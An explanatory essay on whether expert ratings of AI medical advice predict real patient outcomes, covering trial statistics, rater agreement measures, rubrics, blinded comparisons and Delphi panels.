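# Expert ratings and measured outcomes as evidence that AI advice is good

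## What is the difference between advice that experts approve of and advice that works?

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues compared clinicians who had help from an AI system with those who didn't, in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. Expert reviewers were more likely to approve of the treatment plans written by clinicians who had the AI. But there was no clear difference in how patients fared. After two weeks, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the rest.

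The AI in that trial was a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from text and writes answers, like the models behind ChatGPT. People ask LLMs to diagnose their symptoms, suggest how to treat a patient, choose a research idea or advise them on running a business. Researchers mostly check whether the answers are good by showing them to specialists. An expert rating is a specialist's judgment of how good a piece of advice looks, made without knowing what followed from it. An outcome is what happened to the person or project afterwards, such as recovery, profit or exam results.

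People are already acting on AI advice, so it matters in practice how well expert ratings substitute for measured outcomes. In *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, the cardiologist Eric Topol cites a March 2026 survey of 1,700 American doctors in which 72% used generative AI for something and 35% used it for decisions in direct patient care. He also cites surveys of the public in which between 32% and 73% of people had asked a chatbot about their health in the past year.

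### Structure, process and outcome

Medicine had this problem long before AI. The usual vocabulary comes from physician Avedis Donabedian's *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted in *The Milbank Quarterly* in 2005), which divides quality into structure, process and outcome. Structure is the setting, including the equipment, the staff's qualifications, and how the institution manages its administration and finances. Process is what clinicians do, such as whether they take a full history, order sensible tests and can justify the treatment they choose. Outcome is what happens to the patient, in terms of recovery, restored function and survival.

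A process measure describes how people did the work rather than the result. Researchers can get one by asking an expert, but they can also count how many patients had a malaria test before they received malaria drugs. Outcome measures can involve experts too. In the Kenyan trial, a panel of experts decided which patients counted as treatment failures, but this was still an outcome measure because the panel was judging what had happened to the patients.

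Donabedian concluded that outcomes remain, by and large, "the ultimate validators" of the quality of care, but he also listed reasons they are awkward to use. Some take decades to appear, and many things besides medical care influence them. People can also measure the wrong outcome, such as survival in a disease that disables but does not kill. And reviewers can't tell from a bad outcome alone where the care went wrong, though they can find out by reviewing the process.

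Judging the process has its own weakness, because it assumes that the profession already knows what good care is and checks only whether the clinician applied it. In one of Donabedian's examples, doctors considered it good medicine to fix a congenitally dislocated hip in a certain position, but the result could be crippling for Navajo patients, who spent much of their time sitting on the floor or in the saddle. A reviewer reading the surgical notes would have found nothing to object to. The fixed hip was the surgeon's goal, but for the patient it was a means of getting about. Donabedian thought of care in general as a chain like this, in which each goal is a means to a further one.

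### The steps from advice to result

Several steps have to go right before advice helps anyone. Suppose an LLM recommends a course of antibiotics. The advice has to be correct, and the patient has to understand it, get the drug, start taking it, and finish the course at the right dose. The drug then has to work, which it will not if the bacteria are resistant.

The table gives each step an invented success rate of 90% and starts with 100 people. Each rate applies only to the people who got through the step before, so the rates multiply.

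| Step | Success rate (invented) | People left out of 100 | Does a rater see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advice is correct | 90% | 90 | Yes, as far as current knowledge goes |
| The person understands it | 90% | 81 | No, though clear wording is a clue |
| The person follows it | 90% | 73 | No |
| The person carries it out properly | 90% | 66 | No |
| The action has the expected effect | 90% | 59 | No, the rater can only predict it |

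A rater who reads the 100 answers reports that 90 were good, and is right. Only 59 people get the intended result.

Real steps can lose many more people than this. *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine* (Scott and Glasziou, 2012) describes a "leaky pipe" with seven steps between published research and a patient's benefit, from the clinician's awareness of the research to the patient's adherence to the treatment. It puts average adherence at no more than 50%. If the "follows it" step keeps 50% of people and every other step keeps 90%, 33 of the 100 people reach the end. The step that raters do see is also less reliable than it looks. Scott and Glasziou estimate that 20% to 30% of clinical interventions may be unnecessary or even harmful on current evidence, yet doctors were recommending them.

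Ratings can favor the worse source of advice if the losses differ between sources. If the losses were the same, ratings would exaggerate the benefit but still put the better source on top. For example, one system might be correct 95% of the time but write so densely that only 70% of people understand it, while a plainer system is correct 85% of the time and 90% of people understand it. If 90% of people get through each remaining step, a panel that scored only correctness would choose the dense system, even though it gets about 48 people in 100 to the intended result and the plainer one gets about 56.

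### What a trial adds

Even a count of good results does not show how much the advice helped, because some people who drop out get better anyway and some who finish would have recovered without it. Measuring the effect requires a comparison with similar people who did not get the advice. A randomized controlled trial (RCT) provides this by deciding at random who gets it. Because assignment does not depend on who is sicker, richer or more careful, the groups in a large enough trial start out much alike, and researchers can credit a later difference to the advice.

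Trials often report the difference between two groups as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in the other. The odds are the number of cases in which the event happened divided by the number in which it did not. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. In the Kenyan trial, the odds ratio for an appropriate treatment plan was 1.71 in favour of the clinicians with AI. If half the plans were appropriate without AI (odds of 1), the share with AI would be about 63%, an increase of about a quarter, not 71%. When an event is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the probabilities, so an odds ratio of 0.77 means roughly 23% fewer events.

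A trial observes a limited number of people, so its result is an estimate. The confidence interval around it is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Agweyu and colleagues give an interval of 1.25 to 2.34 for the treatment plans. All of it lies above 1, the value that would mean no difference, so chance is a poor explanation for the better ratings. For treatment failure, the odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The raw percentages lean slightly the other way, but the researchers adjusted for each patient's clinic and clinician, which brought the ratio below 1. The interval is compatible with both no difference and a sizeable benefit. A trial report would describe this result as "no significant difference", which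 is a weaker claim than that the AI made no difference.

### Where the evidence lies

Very few studies in the literature could settle such questions. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, used LLMs to help sort 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. The model dealt with simulated scenarios in 1,857 of them and did exam-style tasks in 1,704. The other 1,048 used data from real patients, but this can include having a model read the records of patients whose treatment ended years ago. Only 19 of the 4,609 studies, about one in 240, were prospective randomized trials, which assign people at the outset and follow them forward. At least a quarter of all the studies had samples smaller than 30.

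A later count gives a similar result. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) mapped 11,628 records in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, up to June 2026 and found 84 randomized trials, or 0.7%. The percentage is rough, because the total includes reviews and commentaries and the count relied on PubMed's labels, which probably miss some trials. The trend is more informative. Quarterly output grew 45-fold from the start of 2023, while the share of studies with a randomized, controlled or prospective design peaked at 3.3% in the spring of 2025 and was 2.5% a year later. Among 678 papers on agentic systems, which carry out tasks with some independence, seven had such a design.

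The evidence in mental health looks no better. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* (2026) cites a review of 60 studies of ChatGPT, of which 83% had no human participants and three were controlled trials.

Even these small numbers overstate how often anyone measured an outcome, because a randomized trial can simply score how people handle invented cases. Topol describes one such trial, in which members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios with an LLM's help. He contrasts this evidence with the trials of older AI that reads medical images. He counts 44 randomized trials for colonoscopy alone, and a trial of AI in mammography enrolled more than 100,000 women. The colonoscopy trials involved real patients, though they counted polyps, a surrogate endpoint (a quicker measurement that stands in for the outcome of interest, here cancer).

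### Why ratings dominate

The most obvious reason to use expert ratings is that they take less time and money to collect than measured outcomes. A specialist can score a written answer in minutes. The AI in the Kenyan trial cost about four US cents per patient, but measuring its effect required 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients, most of whom the researchers had to trace again after two weeks.

Trials need far more patients when the outcome is rare. Death and hospital admission are the outcomes that matter most, but they seldom happen in primary care, and only 31 of the 9,347 patients in the main analysis had one or the other. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and Agweyu and colleagues report that the trial was not extended because of the logistics and resources required. A more common outcome that is more directly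 linked to the advice is easier to study, but it usually matters less to the patient. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes this as a trade-off in any trial between endpoints that can be clearly attributed to the LLM and more clinically meaningful endpoints, such as mortality, which have many other causes.

Speed is the reason people give most often. A randomized trial takes one to two years from design to publication, while developers replace their models every six to nine months. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the median randomized trial tested a model that was 21 months old when the trial was published, compared with three months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review). Topol points out that this delay lets enthusiasts answer any disappointing result by saying the model was old and weak.

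Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute trials' use of older models more to the choice of model than to the length of the research. Among studies of model families that were still receiving new releases, trials tested models about as recent as those in other studies. The overall gap in recency arose because 62% of the trials had tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. This argument is only partly convincing, because it rests on 22 trials and can mistake slow research for a poor choice of model. A team that began in 2023 with what was then the current model, and published in 2025, would count as having chosen a discontinued one.

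Trials also raise ethical problems. A specialist can mark down a dangerous answer without anyone being harmed, but a trial exposes real people to the advice, so it needs their consent and has to exclude some people. The Kenyan researchers excluded patients who needed emergency stabilization or could not give informed consent, and bad advice could do the most harm to some of them. Some expert review also has to come before any trial, because no one should randomly assign patients to advice that specialists think is unsafe. Raj Manrai, a senior co-author of a 2026 paper in *Science* in which LLMs did well against doctors on written cases, says in a passage quoted by Topol that the results call for prospective clinical trials.

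## How do experts rate AI advice, and how far do they agree?

Researchers mostly collect expert ratings in one of four ways. Experts score each answer on a numerical scale, check it against a rubric, pick the better of two answers, or decide the case themselves so that researchers can compare their decision with the AI's. The formats measure somewhat different things, and a system that does well in one can do badly in another.

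### Scales and the criteria behind them

On a five-point scale, raters respond to a statement such as "this answer is accurate" with a number from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). This is quick, and researchers can average the numbers. But the scale doesn't define the difference between a 3 and a 4, so a strict rater and a lenient one can have the same opinion of an answer and score it differently.

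*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people rated LLMs' answers about health. The most common format was a five-point scale, used in 24 studies. Another 23 used scoring schemes that the researchers had written for their own study, 14 combined several methods, and only two relied on a validated questionnaire alone. The studies used many different names for their criteria, which the reviewers sorted into six groups.

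| Criterion | What the rater judges | Studies (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the answer is correct, current and in line with guidelines and evidence | 56 |
| Relevance | Whether it addresses the question, fits the context and gives advice people can act on | 38 |
| Completeness | Whether it covers everything essential in enough detail | 37 |
| Clarity | Whether the intended reader could understand it | 27 |
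| Safety | Whether it could cause harm or confusion, and whether it includes warnings | 18 |
| Consistency | Whether it contradicts itself, or changes when someone repeats the question | 13 |

None of the six is an outcome. The closest is potential harm, which raters judged in 12 studies, but that is a prediction of what an answer might do. Outcomes are missing partly because the reviewers looked for human evaluations of written answers, so a trial that only counted recoveries would not have qualified.

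Some of the criteria go beyond correctness to later steps between advice and result, such as whether people will understand the advice. Yang and colleagues criticize studies in which clinicians judged how comprehensible or empathetic an answer would seem to patients, when patients could have judged that themselves. They also found that "usefulness" meant relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others, and that five studies did not define their criteria. Of the 71 panels, 47 had five raters or fewer, and 22 had only one or two.

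### Rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. The best-known example in medicine is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians wrote the criteria, which differ between conversations. Each criterion carries points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. A grader, usually another LLM, marks each criterion as met or not. The score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum possible.

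In an invented example, a user describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for using plain language, and subtracts 8 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. An answer that tells the user in plain language to call an ambulance, but also recommends a drug without asking about allergies, gets 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 of 20 possible points, or 30%.

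With a rubric, physicians decide in advance what matters and by how much, and the grader only has to check whether it is there. This makes scores more comparable and much cheaper to produce, and developers can also use rubrics to train models. But a response gets no credit for a good point that no physician thought of. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) objects to rubrics for this reason, and cites research in which they were less accurate than direct comparisons, particularly in fields that demand a lot of expertise.

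### Blinded comparisons

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same question and says which is better. Feng and colleagues used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. They had 149 American physicians compare its answers with those of three general-purpose models. The raters saw questions from their own specialty and did not know which system had written which answer. They rated each pair on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" for accuracy, usefulness for care, sourcing, ease of verification and completeness.

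The main result was each system's "win difference", the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, the win difference was 25 points for OpenEvidence, minus 21 for GPT-5.5, and close to zero for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Raters who compare two answers don't have to agree on what a score of 4 means. But the comparison doesn't measure either answer against an absolute standard, so one can be rated better even when both would harm the patient.

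Feng and colleagues also had the three general-purpose models compare the same pairs. The models generally agreed with the physicians on the best system but not on the order of the others, and GPT-5.5 clearly preferred its own answers. This is a reason for caution about LLM graders, although these models were judging without a rubric, which is harder than checking answers against one.

### Agreement with what specialists decided

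Researchers can also compare the AI's decision with the one specialists reached, instead of asking experts to rate it. In cancer care, the natural comparison is with the tumor board, a meeting where doctors from several specialties agree on a patient's treatment.

In *ARTEMIS* (Lamberti, Panzuto and colleagues, 2026), nine Italian experts chose drug treatments for 20 invented patients with neuroendocrine tumors, a rare group of cancers, and the most common choice for each patient became the reference. Two versions of GPT that the researchers had given specialist material matched this reference in 70% of cases, and a plain version matched it in 60%. The average expert agreed with the panel 63.8% of the time.

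Lamberti and colleagues acknowledge that their figures measure agreement, not correctness, so the figures don't show that the adapted systems chose better treatments than the experts did. A system that always gave the majority view would score 100% even in cases where the dissenting expert was right. With only 20 cases, the confidence interval around 70% is also wide, from about 55% to 85%. The result also depends heavily on what counts as a match. Lamberti and colleagues cite agreement of 16% in a study of breast cancer tumor boards and about 87% in one of colorectal cancer, which used a permissive definition.

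### How researchers measure agreement

Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different raters give the same item the same score. The raw percentage of agreement can overstate it, because raters sometimes agree by chance. If two raters each approve 90% of answers at random, they will agree on 82% of them on average (both approve 81% and both reject 1%).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

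A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two raters agreed on 85% of answers and chance alone would produce 82% agreement, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. For scales with several points, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts ratings that are close as partial agreement.

Percent agreement and weighted kappa can give very different impressions of the same data. Feng and colleagues report that pairs of physicians agreed between 74% and 77% of the time, but they counted any two ratings within one point of each other as agreement. Two people picking at random from five options would agree by that standard 52% of the time. Weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the criteria and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify. The researchers call most of these values moderate to high, but on a scale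 that many medical researchers use, 0.21 to 0.40 is only "fair".

The usual measure of agreement on numerical scores is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from raters scoring some answers consistently higher than others, rather than from differences between raters or random error. An ICC of 0.4 means 40% of the variation comes from the answers.

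The ICC can even be negative. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), Yao, Sun and colleagues asked six LLMs to plan a study of which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Some of the plans came from models with access to a package of research procedures supplied by the researchers' own company. Two experts rated all 21 plans on a seven-point scale without knowing which came from models with the package. The ICC for a single rating was −0.15. An estimated ICC can fall below zero when the raters disagree more than the plans differ, even though the true share of variation can't.

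The experts' scores for the same plan differed by only 0.67 points on average, but the plans differed from one another by even less, which left the experts few differences to agree on. Plans made with the package scored 0.39 points higher (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.90). Averaging over enough plans can show whether a difference smaller than the typical disagreement between experts is real, but 21 plans were too few to tell.

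Agreement can also be low among more than two raters. In *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, ten rheumatology experts rated LLMs' advice on reproductive health, and their agreement coefficients were low.

### What noisy ratings do to a correlation

Unreliable ratings make it hard to find out whether ratings predict outcomes, because random error in either measurement weakens the correlation between them. The standard formula for this is:

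observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of rating × reliability of outcome)

Random error spreads out both the ratings and the outcomes without making them move together more closely, so the correlation between them shrinks. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8, the ratings have a reliability of 0.4 and the outcome has a reliability of 0.6. The observed correlation is then 0.8 × √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.39. Ratings would seem to account for 15% of the variation in outcomes (0.39 squared), when the true figure is 64% (0.8 squared).

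A weak correlation between ratings and outcomes in a study with one or two raters is therefore poor evidence that experts lack insight. The choice of outcome can weaken the correlation just as much, since one patient's recovery is a very noisy measure of how good the advice was.

Averaging the ratings of more raters makes the result more reliable, because their individual errors partly cancel out. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The table continues the example above.

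| Raters per answer | Reliability of the average rating | Observed correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few raters. Even an unlimited panel gets only to 0.62, because the outcome is still noisy.

### Errors that raters share

This calculation holds only if raters make their errors independently. If they all overrate the same kind of answer, averaging more ratings does not remove the error. The shared error also raises the reliability coefficient, because raters who make the same error agree. Suppose that half of what raters agree on reflects the real quality of the advice and the other half reflects an unrelated preference for confident writing. A huge panel would have a reliability of almost 1, but its average rating would correlate with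 real quality at only about 0.71 (the square root of a half). If all the experts start with the same error, letting them see one another's answers and revise their own, as in a Delphi panel, does not remove it.

Length may be one such preference. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, GPT-5.5's win difference for accuracy was minus 23 when its answer was the shorter of the two and plus 2 when it was the longer. The other general-purpose models showed the same pattern. This does not prove that the raters were wrong, since longer answers have room for more of what a physician needs and may be better, but it is less obvious why they would be more accurate.

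Invented references are a clearer case of a serious fault that experts can miss, even though anyone could find it with a search engine. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) had five hospital physicians in Israel rate answers to dilemmas from their own practice. The researchers then looked up the references and found that 65% of GPT-o1's did not exist, yet this had no effect on the physicians' satisfaction. OpenEvidence invented none, but this did not raise its ratings. The physicians probably did not check the references, and adding more physicians who didn't check would not have helped. A false reference does not make the advice false, and the researchers did not measure whether the advice was correct or what happened to patients.

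### When the rater or the setting changes the rating

Kappos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema*, found that ratings of the same AI advice differed between groups of clinicians. They gave 67 clinicians in 11 countries the same six recommendations from ChatGPT for treating lymphedema, a chronic swelling caused by fluid that does not drain properly. Resident doctors, who were still in training, rated the overall quality at 6.9 out of 9, compared with 6.2 from board-certified doctors and 6.0 from a group of physiotherapists and specialist nurses.

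The residents gave lower ratings than the board-certified doctors for whether the recommendations made their sources clear (2.5 against 4.0), so they weren't simply more generous. But they gave higher ratings on the parts that take experience to judge, such as whether ChatGPT had identified the stage of the disease correctly (7.7 against 6.8). Age could also explain some of this, since the residents were 28 on average and the board-certified doctors 45, and all of them knew they were rating an AI.

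It is less clear whether knowing the source of an answer affects its rating. Ben Shitrit and colleagues had their five physicians rate LLM answers under two conditions. In one, the physicians questioned the models themselves and knew which model they were using. In the other, they received answers without knowing whether an LLM or a human researcher had written them. The median rating of the LLM answers was 4.0 out of 5 in both conditions. This is weak evidence that blinding makes no difference, because the physicians rated different cases in the two conditions, and someone else had questioned the models in the blinded one. By the researchers' calculation, the study might also have missed a difference of less than about half a point.

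Two blinded panels can also contradict each other. In June 2026, a team at NYU Langone reported that general-purpose models outperformed two specialized tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Twelve physicians rated answers to 100 real clinical questions, with three physicians rating each answer (Spichak 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). Within weeks, Feng and colleagues reported the opposite result for OpenEvidence.

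The studies differed in several ways that could explain their different results. The NYU questions came from a hospital version of ChatGPT, while the others came from OpenEvidence, and clinicians may ask the two tools different things. The NYU physicians scored each answer separately, using a rubric and a four-point scale, while the other panel compared pairs of answers within their own specialties. The NYU team also tested earlier versions of GPT and Claude. Feng and colleagues could not say which of these differences was responsible.

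Both studies have also faced questions about conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection for the study in which it came out ahead, ran the survey and paid the raters. None of the researchers worked for the company, and their statistician analyzed the results without knowing which system was which. Still, only 149 of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey, and about half of them had an account with it. Both account holders and the rest favored its answers on accuracy, but account holders did so more strongly (a win difference of 34 points, against 23). OpenEvidence accused the NYU team of hiding a conflict of interest. According to Spichak, the company said the team had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and had published the study after being refused. Eric Oermann, one of the NYU researchers, stands by the results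 and says the team disclosed its relevant interests.

Researchers could settle the matter by putting both sets of questions to the same panel in both formats. Feng and colleagues have released their questions, answers and ratings, but the NYU team has published only its rubric and some sample questions.

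## What does agreement in a Delphi panel show?

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round they see how the group answered and may revise their own answers. Researchers often treat the resulting consensus as stronger evidence than the separate opinions of a few specialists, and some have used the method to judge AI advice. How much the consensus is worth depends partly on whether the experts reached it separately, before they saw one another's answers. If they agreed only afterwards, they may have done little more than move toward the middle.

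### How the rounds work

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s and early 1950s. In one early exercise, described in heise online's *Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After further questionnaires, the range narrowed to 167 to 360, but nobody could check whether the true number lay within it. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described the method's purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts.

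*RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. Many studies begin with open questions so that panelists can name the issues that matter. The researchers turn those issues into closed questions, which each panelist answers alone, with reasons. They then send everyone a summary of the group's answers, usually the median (the middle answer), some measure of spread, and the reasons without names. Panelists keep or change their answers, and the cycle repeats until the answers stop changing, the panel reaches consensus or the planned rounds run out. Two or three rounds are generally enough.

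Anonymity is meant to stop senior or talkative members from dominating. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, tested this with ten graduate students, who answered 20 factual questions either in discussion or by questionnaire. The questionnaire group was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion group on 7, a difference that could be due to chance. Other RAND experiments also found questionnaires more accurate, though not all did so clearly.

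### Where researchers set the threshold

Consensus has no standard definition. A common rule requires a set percentage of ratings to fall above a set point on the scale, and other rules use the median, mean or spread of the ratings. When Khodyakov and colleagues tried five kinds of measure, the results ranged from consensus on almost every question to consensus on none. They advise researchers to choose the measure before collecting data.

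*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains in detail the method that medical researchers often mean by a "modified Delphi". A treatment is "appropriate" for a type of patient if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms by enough to make it worth doing, leaving cost aside. Panelists read a review of the evidence, then rate the treatment for each of hundreds or even thousands of short patient descriptions, from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). They rate first at home, then again after discussing their disagreements at a meeting that lasts a day or two. The meeting makes the process less anonymous than a standard Delphi. The moderator doesn't press for consensus, because the aim is to find out where experts agree.

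A treatment with a median rating of 7 to 9 counts as appropriate, one with 4 to 6 as uncertain, and one with 1 to 3 as inappropriate. But if the panel disagrees, the treatment counts as uncertain whatever the median. A panel of nine usually counts as disagreeing when at least three members rate the treatment 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9.

The table applies four rules to one invented set of nine ratings: 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9.

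| Rule | Result for these ratings | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The median must be at least 7 | Median of 7 | Consensus in favor |
| At least 75% of ratings must be above 7 | 33% | No consensus |
| RAND/UCLA, usual definition of disagreement | Two low ratings, six high | Appropriate |
| RAND/UCLA, an earlier definition (at least one low rating and one high) | Two low ratings, six high | Uncertain |

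A report that a panel "reached consensus" means little unless it also gives the rule used to define consensus and the distribution of ratings. The rating scale matters too, because agreement is more likely on a scale with fewer points.

### Three uses with AI

Researchers can use a Delphi panel to rate a model's answers, write reference answers to score the model against, or agree on the scoring criteria.

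In an Italian study of ovarian cancer, *The Consistency and Quality of ChatGPT Responses Compared to Clinical Guidelines* (2024), seven oncologists and seven gynecologists used a five-point scale to rate answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the guidelines of the Italian Association of Medical Oncology. The study is now of historical interest because of the models' age. The researchers took eight clinical questions from the guidelines, such as whether patients with a certain mutation should stay on the drug olaparib after chemotherapy, and put them to both models. They also gave GPT-4 a structured prompt, which told it to act as an Italian team of cancer specialists, rely on guidelines and current evidence, and weigh benefits against harms.

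| Criterion | Guidelines | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.28 | 1.23 | 2.23 | 3.31 |
| Relevance of the evidence | 4.35 | 1.36 | 2.25 | 3.15 |
| Comprehensiveness | 4.53 | 1.11 | 2.13 | 2.95 |
| Applicability in practice | 4.28 | 1.23 | 2.26 | 2.82 |
| Strength of recommendation and evidence | 2.30 | 1.88 | 2.49 | 2.38 |

The researchers concluded that the guidelines scored consistently higher than the models. The guidelines did score higher on the first four criteria, but GPT-4 scored slightly higher on the last, by a margin that could easily be chance. The researchers also concluded that the structured prompt did not significantly improve GPT-4's answers, which is doubtful. Their test statistic can be reproduced exactly from the 20 averages in the table, so the test treated each source as having five data points, regardless of how many physicians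 had rated how many answers. With so little data, even a large improvement could fail to reach significance. The prompt raised the average clarity score by more than a point, and the two confidence intervals are far apart.

The study calls its method a Delphi, but it reports no feedback to the physicians between rounds and no threshold for consensus. Its "three rounds" consisted of asking the models questions repeatedly. The survey also named the source of each answer, so the physicians knew when they were rating an official guideline. In effect this was a single unblinded survey, and it followed no patients. It is good evidence that these physicians preferred the guidelines, but much weaker evidence that a patient treated on GPT-4's advice would have done worse.

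A panel that writes reference answers has more influence, because its mistakes affect the score of every model tested against those answers. If the panel chose the wrong treatment for one patient in ten, a model that was always right would score only 90%. The tumor specialists in the study by Lamberti and colleagues wrote reference answers of this kind. With the RAND/UCLA category of "uncertain", researchers could accept more than one answer in uncertain cases, or leave those cases out, instead of marking a model wrong for giving the answer that a third of the panel chose.

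Agreement on criteria is different, because what makes an answer good is partly a question of values. Medical researchers already use Delphi panels to choose the outcomes that clinical trials should measure, and Khodyakov and colleagues note that such panels can include patients as well as specialists. If patients and doctors agree that an answer should explain the risks of what it recommends, that is a good reason to score answers on whether they do. But even unanimous agreement is not evidence that answers with high scores lead to better health, which researchers would have to test separately.

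### How feedback creates agreement

Feedback can make a panel's estimates converge even if no one learns anything new about the question. Suppose five experts estimate a quantity as 10, 20, 30, 60 and 100, and the true value is 60. The researchers report the median, 30, and everyone moves halfway toward it, which gives 20, 25, 30, 45 and 65. The panel now looks much more certain, because the range has shrunk from 90 to 45. But the median is still 30, half the true value, because everyone moved toward it and no one crossed it.

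An expert who moves toward the group's answer may be acting rationally, because other people's answers are evidence and someone who knows little about the question should probably give them weight. But the group as a whole had all of this information in the first round, and its agreement now makes any error the experts share look more credible.

Some versions of the Delphi method put pressure only on dissenters. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a four-questionnaire procedure in which people whose answers fall outside the middle half of the group must defend or reconsider them. People in the middle don't have to justify theirs, so a dissenter can most easily avoid extra work by moving toward the middle. Khodyakov and colleagues warn that additional rounds can produce "forced consensus", in which panelists change their answers just to finish. Extra rounds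 also lead people to drop out, and if dissenters leave first, agreement rises without anyone changing their mind.

Dalkey tested whether feedback made a group's answers more accurate. His team asked university students questions whose answers they didn't know but could reasonably guess, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. After the first round, the students saw the group's median and the range of the middle half of its answers. In the second round, the median became more accurate on 89 questions, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51. The overall improvement was small compared with how far the answers converged.

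The improvement seems to have come mostly from differences in knowledge among the students. Those who kept their first answer tended to be more accurate than those who changed it, so when the others moved toward the group, the average moved toward the better-informed students' answers. Dalkey found that answers also drifted toward the truth independently of the median, but that the "pull of the median" was much stronger than this drift. Asking the students for their reasons and sharing those reasons did not make the answers more accurate.

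In the first round of the same experiments, questions on which the students' answers were closer together had smaller errors on average, so agreement was an imperfect sign of accuracy. It was a less reliable sign in the second round, because the spread of answers had shrunk more than the error. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. Students guessing at almanac facts are very different from oncologists judging treatments, and specialists may be less willing to yield to the group. Still, the result is a good reason for researchers to publish the first-round ratings along with the final ones.

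### Do patients do better when a panel approves?

The best evidence in favor of expert panels comes from research on heart disease. Hemingway, Crook and colleagues (2001), in *Underuse of Coronary Revascularization Procedures in Patients Considered Appropriate Candidates for Revascularization*, studied two procedures that restore blood flow to the heart: bypass surgery and angioplasty, which widens a narrowed artery with a balloon. Before they recruited any patients, a panel of nine experts rated both procedures for different kinds of patient on the nine-point scale. The researchers then followed 2,552 patients at three London hospitals for a median of 30 months. The patients' doctors treated them without regard to the ratings.

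Bypass surgery was appropriate for 1,353 of the patients according to the panel's ratings, but 26% of them received only medical treatment. Hemingway and colleagues found that these patients died or had a heart attack at about four times the rate of those who had surgery (hazard ratio 4.08, confidence interval 2.82 to 5.93). Angioplasty was appropriate for 908 patients, and the 34% of them who received only medical treatment were more likely to have angina, the chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, at follow-up (odds ratio 1.97). The relation between rating and outcome also held across the whole scale.

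This is a much better test than asking a second panel whether it agrees with the first, but nobody assigned the treatments at random. Doctors may have avoided operating on patients who were too frail for surgery and would have done worse anyway. That could explain part of the fourfold difference. It explains the gradient less well, because it should make surgery look good even in patients the panel thought shouldn't have it.

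In *Underuse of Coronary Revascularization Procedures*, a letter to the journal, Modest (2001) asked what the panel's criteria were based on. Heart procedures had already been through many trials, and RAND/UCLA panelists read a review of the evidence before they rate anything, so the experts may partly have been passing on what earlier trials had found. If so, their success would be weak evidence of how well a panel can judge advice that no trials have tested, which is when people most need a panel.

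A study of carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck, comes closer to answering this. When a panel rated the operation in 1984, only one randomized trial existed. Six more followed over the next 14 years. According to Fitch and colleagues, the trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 types of patient and refuted none. But those 44 types accounted for only about 30% of operations, so the ratings that applied to most operations remained untested.

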